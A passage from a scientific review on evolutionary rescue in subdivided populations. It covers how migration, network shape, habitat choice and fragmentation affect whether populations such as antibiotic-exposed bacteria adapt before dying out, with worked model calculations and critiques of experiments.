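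This explanation is speculative. Crustaceans had all but disappeared from the pH 4 tanks before the lethal phase, and from every tank soon after it began, so immigrant predators can have mattered only in the earlier weeks and mainly in the milder tanks. Alternatively, dispersal may have had a modest effect that the experiment missed because tanks under identical treatment varied a great deal. The researchers measured phytoplankton by their pigments, which distinguish only a few broad groups, so they could not tell how much species had adapted and how much resistant species had replaced sensitive ones.

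### Twelve strains and two antibiotics

The most recent of these experiments found that connection strongly affected survival. In *Resistance variation and bacterial interactions shape adaptation*, Batra, Tueffers and colleagues (2026) mixed 12 strains of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that often infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. The strains already differed in resistance, so rescue could come from standing variation as well as new mutations.

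Batra and colleagues compared six treatments: gentamicin alone, piperacillin with tazobactam, two schedules that alternated between these drugs, both drugs together, and no drug. They set the doses to cut the number of cells by 99.9%. Each treatment had eight wells without mixing and eight with it. Every day, the researchers moved 2% of the culture to fresh medium. They transferred each unmixed culture straight to its corresponding new well, but combined the eight mixed cultures first, so on average seven-eighths of the cells that founded a new well came from other wells. After 14 days of treatment, they grew the cultures for one day without antibiotics to see which populations were still alive.

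More populations survived with mixing, and they adapted faster. The difference in speed was clearest for piperacillin, to which the unmixed populations never adapted, and for piperacillin and gentamicin together. Unmixed populations adapted to gentamicin alone within two days. Further tests showed that resistance mutations arise less often against piperacillin than against gentamicin, which probably explains why piperacillin was harder to survive.

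Mixing also preserved more strains for the first 11 days, although only four of the original 12 remained at the end in any of the sequenced populations. The same resistance mutations spread through all the mixed wells of a treatment, while the unmixed wells ended up with a greater variety. Mixing lets mutants from different wells compete, so the best can take over everywhere, whereas an inferior mutant in a separate well may succeed because no better one ever arrives.

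The improved survival is compatible with the theory that movement should not change the chance of rescue when all patches deteriorate at once, as happened when all eight wells received the same drug on the same day. The theory concerns the chance that the population survives anywhere, whereas Batra and colleagues counted surviving wells. Suppose each well has a 10% chance of producing a resistant line that lasts. If the wells are separate, 0.8 of them survive on average. If they share their cells every day, a single success can save all eight. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so about 4.6 wells survive on average. The chance that the bacteria survive in at least one well is 57% in both cases.

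Eight wells that share cells every day tend to survive or die out together, so they are closer to one large population than to eight separate ones. The test that found a significant effect on survival treated each well as a separate case, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Because mixing continued throughout treatment, survivors could also refill failing wells every day, as in demographic rescue.

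Mixing might have helped simply by joining eight populations into a larger one, so Batra and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effects of size and diversity. They grew the 12-strain mixture, and two of its most successful strains on their own, in volumes of 2 and 4 millilitres. Under piperacillin, all the single-strain populations died, while some of the mixed ones survived. Doubling the volume did not speed up adaptation. Batra and colleagues conclude that diversity was responsible, most likely because strains benefit from compounds that other strains release.

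There is good evidence that diversity helped, but weaker evidence that population size did not. The second experiment only doubled the population, whereas mixing had combined eight wells. The researchers compared the speed of adaptation between volumes only under gentamicin, to which resistance mutations are common. Population size should matter most when such mutations are rare, as they are for piperacillin. The benefits of interaction are also uncertain, because the other ten strains never faced the drug alone. One of them was among the most resistant to piperacillin and had taken over some of the unmixed wells in the first experiment. The mixture may have survived because it contained a strain like that one rather than because its members helped one another.

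### Whether the shape of the network matters

In all the experiments so far, movement was either local or through a shared pool. Theorists have also taken an interest in star networks, in which several outer patches, the leaves, exchange migrants only through a central hub.

Theories differ on whether a star-shaped network, in which outer patches (leaves) connect only through a central hub, changes a beneficial mutation's chance of eventually taking over. Classical population genetics predicts that the arrangement of patches should make little difference, as long as each patch sends out as many migrants as it receives. Evolutionary graph theory, which represents a population as points joined by lines, predicts that some shapes, including stars, can raise that chance. Both predict that a star hinders a mutation if the hub mainly sends migrants out, because a mutant that arises in a leaf then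 has little chance of reaching the other patches.

Chakraborty, Nemzer and Kassen (2023), in *Experimental evidence that network topology can accelerate the spread of beneficial mutations*, compared four patches arranged as a star, with a central hub connected to three outer patches ("leaves"), with four patches that all shared migrants equally. They grew *P. aeruginosa* in a low dose of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin and added one resistant mutant for every thousand ordinary cells in one leaf. The mutant had a growth advantage of about 20%. The researchers tracked its share of the population for five or six days (about 35 to 40 generations).

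The result depended on how many cells moved each day:

| Migration rate | Where the resistant mutant spread faster |
|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | In the well-mixed network |
| 1% and 10% | No detectable difference |
| 0.001% and 0.01% | In the star, modestly and for a short time |

At high migration rates, the well-mixed network has the advantage of direct routes between all patches, while a mutant in a star needs two steps to get from one leaf to another. At low rates, the main obstacle is that a few mutants arriving in a new patch may easily die out by chance, as most single rescue mutants do. Slow migration gives the mutant time to take over its original patch before many migrants leave. The star then concentrates those migrants in the hub, where their greater number makes them more likely to establish themselves. The hub can then supply the other leaves in the same way.

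Results from individual patches were consistent with this account. At the lowest migration rate, the mutant in the star tended to spread from its original leaf to the hub first, while in the well-mixed network it was equally likely to reach any of the other patches first. The star's lead also grew and lasted longer, about 30 generations, when Chakraborty and colleagues carried fewer cells over each day and sent more migrants into the hub than out of it. Chance losses should be more common with fewer cells, so a network that reduces those losses should help more.

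They also simulated the process with 1,600 spaces in each patch. The star network helped most when about one mutant per generation moved along each connection from a patch where mutants had filled the available space. If the antibiotic leaves room for mutants in 800 of the spaces, for example, that is a migration rate of 1 in 800, or about 0.1%. The best rate therefore depends on patch size, so a percentage from one experiment cannot simply be applied to a network with larger or smaller patches.

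Some of the evidence for the star is weak. The researchers ran a separate experiment for each migration rate, so differences between rates could partly reflect differences between runs. They also chose some of the days for comparison after seeing where the fitted curves crossed, which makes a chance difference more likely to look significant. The agreement between the experiments and the simulation is stronger evidence for the effect.

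The experiment measured how fast resistance spreads once it exists, not evolutionary rescue. The dose was low enough for the ordinary bacteria to keep growing, so the population would have survived without the mutant, which the researchers had supplied. The speed of spread can matter for rescue when patches deteriorate one after another, because a mutant helps a patch only if it arrives before the last residents die. The researchers did not test whether a lead of a day or so would have saved any patches.

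### Why the results differ

The most consistent finding across these experiments is that earlier exposure matters. In baker's yeast and soil microbes, rescue was most frequent in populations that had both lived with milder stress and exchanged migrants. In the streptomycin experiment, populations with both recovered fastest. Dispersal can spread resistant types but does not create them, so it helps little until selection somewhere in the network has made them common enough to spread.

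Experiments disagree on whether dispersal changes the final outcome. In his 2017 review, Bell judged that dispersal had "pronounced and repeatable effects" on rescue in the laboratory, and he called extending this work to the field a major task. The two experiments that followed in 2019 and 2020 differed: one found no consistent effect, and the other found an effect only on speed.

A simple reason for these null results is that the phytoplankton recovered in every acidified pond and the bacteria recovered in every streptomycin well. Under the formula for rescue by new mutation, a benefit is hard to see when rescue is already almost certain. Doubling the population in the earlier worked example raised the chance of rescue from 33% to 55%. But a population that would produce five successful mutants on average already has a chance above 99%, and doubling that number makes no visible difference.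 Large cultures of bacteria can easily be in this position. They may still recover sooner if migrants have brought in resistant cells beforehand. A community that starts with 100 times as many resistant cells reaches full density almost seven doublings earlier, but the difference disappears once the slower community has also filled its well. These null results therefore do not mean that dispersal would be useless to a small population that is likely to die out.

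The advantage of local over global dispersal is even less consistent, appearing in the yeast experiment but not in the streptomycin wells or the ponds. Scale may partly explain this, since the yeast experiment had 60 wells and the other two had groups of four. In a row of four wells, a resistant line can spread from one end to the other in three steps, and a shared pool contains cells from only three other places. A pool on a large plate mixes cells from many more conditions, so more of the cells a stressed well receives may be unsuited to it.

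Batra and colleagues found that even complete mixing was beneficial, but in their experiment all eight wells of a treatment received the same drugs. Resistance was useful in every well at the same time, and no well was a source of cells adapted to milder conditions. Their result is therefore little evidence about networks in which some patches are still healthy, where heavy mixing could swamp the resistant types.

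The same published dispersal rate can also mean very different amounts of immigration. In the ponds, 1% meant that about one in a hundred organisms in a tank came from elsewhere after each exchange, while in the streptomycin experiment it meant that immigrants made up between a third and a half of the cells that founded a new culture. By this measure, the streptomycin wells were closer to Batra and colleagues' fully mixed wells than to the ponds.

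Both of those experiments, and the one with 12 strains, compared isolation with a single migration rate. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the rate from 0.001% to 30%, but in populations that were not at risk of extinction. To find the rate above which more migration reduces survival, an experiment would have to test an equally wide range in populations that could die out.

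## When movement between patches raises or lowers the chance of rescue

With mathematical models, researchers can compare the same threatened population at every migration rate from zero to complete mixing, which those experiments did not do. In most of these models, the chance of rescue first rises with migration and then falls. In some, it rises again when nearly every individual moves.

### A failing patch beside a healthy one

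In the model of Uecker and colleagues, patches deteriorate one after another, θ generations apart, and a share m of all offspring enters a common pool each generation. These offspring settle evenly across all the patches, including the ones they came from. Each healthy patch then fills to its capacity, K, while the wild type in a deteriorated patch shrinks at rate r. Rescue mutants arise at rate u, grow at rate z in deteriorated patches and have a disadvantage s in healthy ones.

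In the earlier example, a population had a 33% chance of rescue by new mutation, with r = 0.1, z = 0.02 and one rescue mutant arising per generation at full size. Suppose this population has 20,000 members in two patches of 10,000, and the second patch deteriorates 1,000 generations after the first. Suppose the mutation is also lethal in a healthy patch (s = 1), so there are no mutants before the change begins.

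Without migration, the wild type in the first patch dies out within about 100 generations. Unless a mutant has already rescued the patch, it then stays empty for 900 generations, and no mutation can arise there.

If 2% of offspring enter the pool, half of them land back in their own patch, so about 100 individuals from the healthy patch reach the failing one each generation. Their descendants dwindle by about 10% a generation, but new arrivals replace them, and the failing patch settles at about 830 wild-type individuals. Over 1,000 generations, these individuals produce about 41 mutants that would not have existed without movement between the patches.

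Migration also moves about 1% of a mutant's offspring into the healthy patch, where they die, so the mutant's line grows by about 1% a generation instead of 2%. The line's chance of surviving long term drops from 4% to about 2%.

Uecker and colleagues combine the two effects in a simple approximation for two patches:

P ≈ 1 − exp(−[4zuK/r + 2uθ(z − m/2)N])

Here K is the capacity of one patch, and N is the number of wild-type individuals that immigration maintains in the failing patch, Km(1 − r)/(m(1 − r) + 2r). The first term in the square brackets is the expected number of successful mutants without migration. The second is the number that migration adds, and it counts as zero once m exceeds 2z. For the example, the formula gives these values:

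| Share entering the pool (m) | Wild type kept in the failing patch | Mutants arising among them in 1,000 generations | Chance that each founds a lasting line | Chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 220 | 11 | 3.5% | 54% |
| 1% | 431 | 22 | 3% | 65% |
| 2% | 826 | 41 | 2% | 71% |
| 3% | 1,189 | 59 | 1% | 63% |

The chance of rescue peaks where the migration rate m roughly equals the mutant's advantage z. Uecker and colleagues found the same with more than two patches, and the number of patches made only a moderate difference. A mutant with a larger advantage can lose more of its offspring and still spread, so a larger z moves the peak to a higher migration rate and makes it broader.

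The approximation becomes less accurate as migration increases. At m = 4% it puts the chance of rescue back at 33%, which is too low because it ignores mutants that arise shortly before the second patch deteriorates. These mutants need to survive only a few generations before they can grow in both patches. The true decline is more gradual. When all offspring enter the pool, the chance of rescue from a mutation that is lethal in healthy patches is back to about what it was without migration.

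### When the arrangement of patches makes no difference

In the example, migration helps only during the 1,000 generations when one patch is healthy and the other is not. This explains why Uecker and colleagues found that dividing a population makes no difference if there is no migration or if all patches deteriorate at once.

Without movement between patches (m = 0), each patch produces uK/r mutants during its own decline, whether it deteriorates first or last. The total is therefore the same as for one large population and does not depend on the interval θ.

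If θ = 0, movement between patches doesn't change the chance of rescue. All patches are equally bad and equally crowded at any moment, so a mutant that leaves one patch has the same prospects in the next. Wild-type emigrants and immigrants balance, and the whole population shrinks at rate r. Movement still has no effect if crowding slows the mutants' growth, because all the patches empty at the same pace.

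Both results depend on mutants being rare in every patch before the change. In small patches, however, a mutant that reproduces as well as the original type, or nearly as well, can take over a whole patch by chance before the drug arrives. According to *Spatial structure facilitates evolutionary rescue by drug resistance*, this is how subdivision can make rescue more likely even when the drug reaches every patch at once.

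### How much migration is too much

A mutation that is merely costly in healthy patches can tolerate more migration than a lethal one, because some of the emigrants' descendants return. To find the limit, let m now be the share of individuals that actually cross from one patch to the other each generation. In the failing patch, the mutants' numbers grow by a share z and shrink by a share m. In the healthy patch, they shrink by s + m, while immigrants from the failing patch replace some of them. When these flows balance, the healthy patch holds m/(s + m) mutants for each one in the failing patch. A share m of those cross back, so the net growth of mutants in the failing patch is

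z − m + m²/(s + m) = z − ms/(s + m)

This reaches zero at m = zs/(s − z). With z = 0.02 and s = 0.5, the limit is about 0.021. If more than about 2.1% of individuals cross each way per generation, mutants cannot spread while the second patch is healthy, however long it stays that way. This is swamping. (Uecker and colleagues count everyone who enters the pool. With two patches, half of those return to where they started, so the same limit is about 4.2% on their scale.)

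The limit depends mostly on z. Raising s from 0.5 to 1 lowers the limit only from 2.1% to 2.0%. But if s is smaller than z, there is no limit, because the mutant gains more in the failing patch than it loses in the healthy one, so its average growth rate is positive even with complete mixing.

In this calculation, swamping happens only because mutants leave the patch. Wild-type immigrants don't hinder the mutants, because a failing patch has spare room. If the immigrants did compete with the mutants for food or space, less migration would be enough to stop the mutants from spreading.

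Staying below the swamping limit does not guarantee that migration helps. For new mutations in two patches of equal size, some migration gives a better chance of rescue than none when

s/z < rθ

The left side compares what the mutant loses in a healthy patch with what it gains in a deteriorated one. The higher this ratio, the more a mutant loses by moving back to the healthy patch. The right side measures how unequal the populations of the two patches become. If the wild type declines fast (a large r), the deteriorated patch soon has far fewer individuals than the healthy one, so far more move into it than out of it. The longer the second patch stays healthy (a large θ), the longer this inflow lasts.

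With the same z and s as before, s/z = 25. Suppose the wild type halves each generation, so r = 0.5. If the second patch deteriorates 500 generations after the first, rθ = 250, well above 25, and migration helps. If it deteriorates after 40 generations, rθ = 20, and the condition predicts no benefit.

The condition only shows whether introducing a small amount of migration improves the chance of rescue, not by how much or which migration rate is best. It is also approximate. In simulations, the chance of rescue hardly changed with migration when s/z was greater than rθ, but it already rose slightly when the two were equal. A result close to the boundary therefore suggests that migration has little effect either way.

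The effect of migration on rescue depends on its direction and on the patches' relative sizes. If most migrants move from the healthy patch to the failing one, the failing patch gains wild-type individuals and mutants while losing few of its own mutants, so migration helps over a wider range of conditions. If most move the other way, migration removes mutants from the only place where they can grow, and swamping begins at a lower migration rate. A larger healthy patch also makes rescue more likely, mostly because more individuals are still alive when the last decline begins.

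### Mutants that exist before the change

The condition s/z < rθ applies to mutations that arise after the first patch deteriorates. A mutation that is less harmful before then will usually be present already, at a frequency of about u/s, and this standing variation makes migration less useful.

Mutants already in the first patch when it deteriorates are in the only place where they can grow. If nobody migrates, each has a chance of about 2z of founding a lasting line. Migration can only carry some of their offspring into the healthy patch, where they are at a disadvantage. It does give mutants in the healthy patch a way into the failing one, but because they start at that disadvantage, few of their lines survive long enough to benefit. The chance of rescue from standing variation is therefore usually highest without migration. The more rescue depends on these existing mutants, the larger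 the gain from new mutations must be for migration to raise the total chance of rescue.

The second patch also contains mutants just before it deteriorates, even if that happens hundreds of generations after the first patch does. Most of them descend from mutations that occurred after the first patch deteriorated, so they count as new by this method. Uecker and colleagues instead count a mutation as standing variation if it arose before its own patch deteriorated. Two models of the same events can therefore give different shares of rescue from new mutations.

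### Why very high migration can help again

When the mutation is less harmful, the chance of rescue can start to rise again at high migration rates. Uecker and colleagues attribute this to reduced competition in the patches that are still healthy.

Suppose one patch is healthy, the other is failing, and all offspring enter the pool (m = 1). With r = 0.5, the total wild-type population settles at four-thirds of one patch's capacity. The pool divides these individuals equally, so the healthy patch starts each generation two-thirds full. As it refills, each wild-type individual there leaves 1.5 offspring instead of one. A mutant there leaves 10% fewer, or 1.35. In the failing patch, a mutant leaves 1.02 as before. Since half of the mutants land in each patch, their numbers grow by about 18% a generation, even though they leave fewer offspring than the wild type in the healthy patch and only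 slightly more than replace themselves in the failing one.

A milder decline reduces competition much less. At r = 0.1, the healthy patch starts each generation about 91% full, and the same mutant grows by only 0.5% a generation. A harsher change can therefore improve the chance of rescue when migration is high, because each mutant faces less competition, even though the wild type shrinks faster and produces fewer mutants.

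The effect requires a species that breeds fast enough to refill the healthy patch every generation. In the example with r = 0.5, the patch has to grow by half every generation, which is easy for bacteria but impossible for many large animals. If emigrants leave faster than the residents can replace them, the healthy patch shrinks, mutants gain no advantage from relaxed competition, and the chance of rescue can fall sharply. Uecker and colleagues acknowledge that instant refilling is an idealisation and that it requires more offspring as the number of patches grows.

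Crowding in the failing patches can also cancel the benefit. Uecker and colleagues give a two-patch example with complete mixing, r = 0.5 and a mutant with a 1% disadvantage in healthy conditions. With moderate crowding, the mutant grows by about 17% a generation while one patch remains healthy. With crowding twice as strong, immigrants hold it back so much that it shrinks by 10% a generation, which is worse than its 1% disadvantage before either patch deteriorated. A long wait between the two failures then leaves fewer mutants than at the start, so the population has a better chance of rescue if both patches deteriorate at once. Without this kind of crowding, slow deterioration is never worse than sudden deterioration in their model.

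### Where migrants settle, and where rescue begins

Uecker and colleagues assume that migrants settle at random, but animals often choose where to settle. Common lizards and barn owls tend to settle in the habitat that suits them best, while a species of damselfish settles where there are fewer of its own kind. Czuppon, Blanquart and colleagues added such preferences to the model in *The Effect of Habitat Choice on Evolutionary Rescue in Subdivided Populations* (2021). They gave the wild type and the mutant separate biases towards healthy or deteriorated patches and compared each of the four combinations with random settlement.

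Whatever the preference, they found up to three regimes of dispersal. When few individuals move, more dispersal raises the chance of rescue, because mutants born in healthy patches can reach the deteriorated ones, where they have the advantage. At intermediate rates, more dispersal lowers the chance, because too many of the mutants' offspring return to healthy patches. At high rates, more dispersal raises it again, because competition is relaxed. Which regimes appear depends on the mutant's disadvantage in healthy patches. In simulations of a single mutant starting in a healthy patch, the decline at intermediate rates disappeared when the mutant had only about 3% fewer offspring there than the wild type, and was clearly visible at 10%. If the disadvantage is large enough, the rise at high rates disappears instead.

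The chance of rescue was generally highest when both types preferred deteriorated patches, because mutants then went where they outperformed the wild type, and wild-type individuals left room in the healthy patches. The chance was lowest when both preferred healthy patches. Animals that settle where they will have the most offspring may therefore make their population less likely to adapt before the good habitat runs out.

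A preference for deteriorated patches made rescue more likely at some migration rates but not at others. These patches had half the capacity of the healthy ones, and when enough wild-type individuals moved in, there was no room for mutants to spread. At still higher migration rates, the room that opened up in the healthy patches more than made up for this crowding.

The ranking also depends on whether population sizes can change. When Czuppon and colleagues kept every patch full, mutants did best if they preferred deteriorated patches while the wild type stayed in the healthy ones. If individuals settled at random in these full patches, high dispersal only hindered the mutants. Older genetic models that conclude that migration prevents local adaptation also hold population sizes constant, so they leave out the empty space that a declining population creates. They are therefore compatible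 with rescue models in which migration helps.

Most of the mutants that eventually rescued the population first appeared in healthy patches, even though mutants are at a disadvantage there, because healthy patches hold more individuals. At the default settings, with random settlement and half of the patches deteriorated, a healthy patch holds 1,000 wild-type individuals and a deteriorated one about 80. Roughly twelve times as many mutants arise in the healthy patch, so it contributes more successful ones unless each has less than a twelfth of the chance of a mutant that arises in a deteriorated patch. Increasing the mutants' disadvantage in healthy patches lowers that chance, and when Czuppon and colleagues did this, deteriorated patches contributed a larger share.

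Healthy patches therefore supply rescue mutants as well as unadapted individuals in which a mutation might later arise. Mutants that existed before the first patch deteriorated contributed little, especially when patches deteriorated far apart in time, because most of their lineages died out before there were enough deteriorated patches for them to grow.

### When patches differ in other ways

So far, the patches have differed only in whether they have deteriorated, but real habitats also differ in soil, predators and other lasting conditions to which local populations have adapted. Schiffers and colleagues simulated an annual plant that had to adapt to a changing climate while remaining suited to its local soil or surroundings.

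Schiffers and colleagues simulated plants on a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each with room for about five plants. Fifteen genes determined how well a plant suited the climate, and another fifteen determined how well it suited its cell. After 200 generations of stable climate, the temperature rose by 2°C over 100 generations, everywhere at once. With an average of 100 offspring per plant, a population that did not adapt would start to shrink after a rise of about 1°C. They varied how much conditions differed between cells and how far pollen and seeds travelled, with average distances ranging from a twentieth of a cell to 6.4 cells. They ran each combination 100 times.

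Rescue was most likely when seeds and pollen travelled between 0.4 and 2 cells on average. With shorter distances, mutations that helped with the new climate could not spread far. With longer distances, many seeds died because they landed in conditions that did not suit them, such as the wrong soil, and useful climate mutations could be lost with them. The more the cells differed, the shorter the best distance became, and the less likely rescue was overall.

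The dispersal distance that made survival most likely did not produce the fullest recovery. In one of the most varied landscapes, populations were most likely to survive at an average distance of 0.4 cells, but the survivors recovered to only about a sixth of their original numbers. At about 2.5 cells, only 10% of populations survived, but these recovered to about half of their original numbers. Short-distance dispersal lets a few pockets adapt without sending many offspring to places they aren't suited to, but it also keeps useful mutations inside those pockets. The best dispersal distance therefore depends on whether the aim is to avoid extinction or to restore the range.

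The finding that migration makes no difference when all patches deteriorate at once holds only if the patches are alike in every way that matters for survival and large enough for a mutant to establish itself locally. The simulations met neither condition, so their results do not contradict it. Although the climate changed everywhere at once, the cells differed in other ways, which made moving between them disadvantageous throughout. The cells were also tiny. A successful mutant can persist in a patch of 10,000 without outside help, but a lineage confined to a cell of five plants can easily die out by chance, so a useful mutation has to spread to other cells to last.

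### One gene, rare mutants and fixed dispersal

Uecker and colleagues, and Czuppon and colleagues, assume that a single mutation is enough to restore growth. If rescue takes two mutations and the first brings no benefit alone, its carriers decline along with the wild type, and the second mutation has to arise before they die out. Chevin and Bridle note that even the earliest theory of rescue found that the outcome depends on how genetic variation is distributed among genes as well as on how much there is. The simulations of plants with 30 genes suggest that an intermediate amount of movement can still be best when many genes are involved. But the precise results, such as a peak near m = z or swamping at zs/(s − z), apply only to a single gene.

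When Schiffers and colleagues let all 30 genes be inherited independently instead of as one block, the plants adapted much faster and local adaptation did much less to prevent rescue. One likely reason is that a useful climate mutation could then separate from genes suited to the wrong soil.

The mathematics also assumes that mutants are rare while they establish, so each mutant's line succeeds or fails independently of the others, and the wild type declines as if the mutants did not exist. The assumption is reasonable for a population that produces one rescue mutant per generation. It fits poorly where resistant types are common from the start, as they may be in a mixture of a dozen bacterial strains, because they then compete with one another as well as with the wild type. Czuppon and colleagues dropped the assumption in their simulations. Their formulas still ranked the kinds of habitat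 choice correctly but tended to underestimate the chance of rescue, mainly because they treated each mutant as if no more patches would deteriorate after it arose.

All three models keep the tendency to disperse fixed. Schiffers and colleagues point out that dispersal can itself evolve quickly, and they expect this to improve survival in general, but Messinger's predator-prey simulations showed that selection can favour more dispersal than is best for a metapopulation's persistence. The models by Uecker and colleagues and by Czuppon and colleagues also assume that every migrant arrives safely and can reach any patch in one step, so their results cannot explain why Gonzalez and Bell's yeast did better with local dispersal.

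In these models, conditions deteriorate once and never recover. *Slow spatial migration can help eradicate cooperative antimicrobial resistance in time-varying environments* instead simulates bacteria on a grid of 400 patches where conditions keep switching and populations repeatedly crash. Each crash removes the resistant cells from some patches by chance, and migrants bring them back. When crashes are frequent enough, patches lose resistant cells faster than slow migration can restore them, and the resistant type can die out across nearly the whole grid.

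## How isolation can help a population survive

Slow migration harmed the resistant bacteria in that simulation, but in several other models a population does better when its patches exchange few or no migrants. Researchers call such populations fragmented, a word they use for several different changes.

### Three meanings of fragmentation

Fragmentation can mean less movement between patches, habitat split into smaller patches (even if its total area stays the same), or less habitat overall. A road through a forest may cause all three, because it blocks animals, splits the forest in two and replaces some of the trees.

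Losing habitat lowers the chance of rescue because it leaves fewer individuals to produce a mutant. In the earlier example of an undivided population with a 33% chance of rescue by new mutation, halving the habitat would cut that chance to 18%. Models in which fragmentation helps therefore keep total habitat constant and vary only the movement between patches or the size of each patch.

Microbes normally live in small, poorly connected patches. In *Spatial structure*, Bäcker, Doekes and colleagues (2026) describe populations scattered over sinking particles in the ocean, pits in the lining of the gut and grains of soil. Most soil bacteria live in small, disconnected patches inside clumps of clay 50 to 250 micrometres across.

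### Resistance that takes over a patch by chance

In a population of constant size, some individuals leave more descendants than others by luck alone. Among asexual organisms such as bacteria, the descendants of a single individual eventually make up the whole population. If a new mutation is neutral, meaning that it neither helps nor harms its carrier, the carrier is as likely as any other individual to be that ancestor. In a population of N individuals, the mutation therefore has a 1-in-N chance of reaching fixation, meaning that every individual carries it. A harmful mutation can also become fixed by chance, but this is much more likely in a small population than in a large one.

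In *Spatial structure facilitates evolutionary rescue by drug resistance*, Fruet, Müller and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to bacteria that will later face an antibiotic. All the cells are sensitive at first. The drug reaches every patch at the same time and stops sensitive cells from dividing. Mutations arise only during division, so no new mutants appear after that, and the population survives only if it already contains resistant cells.

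One of their examples has ten patches with about 90 cells each. A time unit is roughly how long an uncrowded cell takes to divide, and the death rate is 0.1 per time unit. When the patches are full, births match deaths, so the 900 cells produce about 90 divisions per time unit. With a mutation rate u of 10⁻⁵, a resistant mutant arises about once every 1,100 time units, whether or not the patches are connected.

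If resistance is neutral, each mutant has a 1-in-90 chance of taking over an isolated patch. The first mutant to succeed therefore arises after about 100,000 time units on average, and takes over its patch in only about 900 more. If the same 900 cells form one well-mixed population, a mutant's chance of taking over is 1 in 900, and the average wait is about 1,000,000 time units. In general, the average wait is 1/(nug) with n isolated patches and 1/(ug) in a mixed population, where g is the death rate.

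Suppose the drug arrives after 300,000 time units. These waiting times give the following comparison:

| | Ten isolated patches of 90 cells | One mixed population of 900 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a mutant that will take over | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that one has arisen when the drug arrives | 95% | 26% |
| Average share of cells that are resistant | 26% | 26% |

Isolation can make a population more likely to survive without increasing the average number of resistant cells. In the mixed population, resistance usually either takes over everywhere or disappears, so about three-quarters of such populations have almost no resistant cells when the drug arrives. In the divided population, each patch has its own 26% chance of becoming resistant, and one resistant patch is enough for the population to survive.

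Isolation makes the biggest difference when the drug arrives between 100,000 and 1,000,000 time units. If it arrives much earlier, both populations will probably die out. If it arrives much later, both will probably survive.

### How costly, how common and how isolated

Small patches have a larger advantage when resistance slightly slows cell division than when it doesn't slow it at all. If resistance slows division by 1%, the average wait for a mutant that will take over one of the ten patches rises only to about 160,000 time units. In the mixed population, the wait is about 2 billion, according to Fruet and colleagues, because selection removes mutants much more reliably when there are more cells.

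When the fitness disadvantage is larger, isolation helps only over extremely long times. At a disadvantage of 10%, the average wait in the ten patches is already around 100 million time units. As a rule, isolation is useful on reasonable timescales when the disadvantage is no more than about one divided by the number of cells in a patch, which is about 1% in this example.

Resistant mutants must also be rare, meaning that the total number of cells multiplied by the mutation rate is far below one. Here it is about 0.01. If the population or the mutation rate were much larger, some resistant cells would usually be present when the drug arrived, regardless of how the patches were connected.

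Finally, migration has to be slow enough for a resistant mutant to take over its patch without interference from sensitive immigrants. Fruet and colleagues' condition for this amounts to each patch receiving far fewer than one immigrant per generation, where a generation is ten time units. In their simulations, the benefit had almost vanished at about 0.8 immigrants per generation.

Even after resistance has taken over a patch, the descendants of a sensitive immigrant can replace the resistant residents by the same kind of luck. The population does about as well as a completely isolated one only if such a replacement takes much longer to happen than the next resistant takeover. In the example, each patch would have to receive far less than one immigrant every 120 generations.

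Once the drug has killed the sensitive cells, however, migration helps the survivors refill the empty patches. At one immigrant per 120 generations between full patches, a single resistant patch would take about 7,000 time units to recolonise the other nine. Without migration, those nine would stay empty. Very slow migration therefore preserves most of the benefit of isolation and still lets the population recover its range.

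The result does not depend much on how the patches are arranged. Fruet and colleagues also simulated patches in a grid, a star and a line, and small patches still made survival more likely. They also found a benefit when every patch started with some resistant cells, because resistance is less likely to disappear from every separate patch than from one mixed population.

### Why another model finds no effect

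In Uecker and colleagues' model, dividing a population into patches doesn't change its chance of rescue when all patches deteriorate at once, as they do here. But the model assumes that mutants are rare in every patch before the deterioration, so it leaves out patches that have already become resistant by chance.

Both models cover resistant lines that would have died out eventually but happen to be present when the drug arrives, and they agree about these lines. Fruet and colleagues find that the number of populations these lines save hardly depends on how the cells are divided. The models disagree only about the lines that take over a patch.

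Patch size determines whether such takeovers matter. In a patch of 10,000 individuals, a mutation that reduces fitness by 10% has practically no chance of taking over, so the simpler model is adequate. In a patch of 90, a neutral mutation has about a 1 in 90 chance of taking over, which is too high to ignore.

Many real populations would still have to wait a very long time. Fruet and colleagues consider bacteria that divide once an hour and have ten possible resistance mutations, which together arise once per billion divisions. The first local takeover would take about 100 million hours (more than 11,000 years) with ten patches, but about 1,000 hours (six weeks) with a million.

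A mouse's intestine has roughly 100,000 crypts (small pits in its lining), each holding about 100 to 400 bacteria. The same formula gives a wait of about 14 months there. The effect is therefore plausible in some infections, but it remains a prediction. Fruet and colleagues call for experiments to test it and suggest that robots could maintain the many patches required.

### Surviving in crowded compartments without adapting

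Isolation can also save some individuals without any genetic change. Certain bacteria make enzymes called β-lactamases, which break down penicillin and related antibiotics. Each cell's enzyme also protects its neighbours, an effect called collective defence. A dense group can clear the drug from its surroundings before all its members die, while a sparse group clears it too slowly.

Verdon, Popescu and colleagues (2025), in *Habitat fragmentation enhances microbial collective defence*, model this as a race. While the drug concentration is above 1 microgram per millilitre, the cells die at a constant rate and their enzymes remove the drug. If any cells are left when the concentration falls below that level, the population grows again. With the values in the model, a population exposed to A micrograms per millilitre survives if its density exceeds about

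1.29 million × (A − 1 + 6.7 ln A) cells per millilitre

The term A − 1 is the amount of drug that the cells have to remove. The logarithm appears because the enzymes work more slowly as the drug becomes scarce.

Verdon and colleagues consider 5,000 cells in a tenth of a microlitre, or 50 million cells per millilitre. By the formula, this population, if undivided, can survive a dose of up to about 20 micrograms per millilitre, although the paper also gives a figure of about 16. To survive 35 micrograms per millilitre, it would need about 74 million cells per millilitre, so it dies at that dose.

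They then divide the same volume into 100 sealed compartments and distribute the cells at random. Each compartment gets 50 cells on average, but some get more and others fewer. At the higher dose, cells survive only in compartments with at least 75 of them. If even one compartment has that many, its cells survive and can grow again.

How likely is that? With random filling, only about one compartment in 1,700 has 75 cells or more, so the population has about a 6% chance of surviving somewhere. Verdon and colleagues describe the dose as insufficient to eliminate the divided population, but on this calculation it would usually succeed. Smaller compartments make a much larger difference, because their densities vary more:

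| Dose, in micrograms per millilitre | Undivided | 100 compartments, 50 cells each on average | 500 compartments, 10 cells each on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Survives | About 11% of compartments die | About 33% of compartments die |
| 35 | Dies | About a 6% chance that any compartment survives | Almost certain to survive, in about 8% of compartments |

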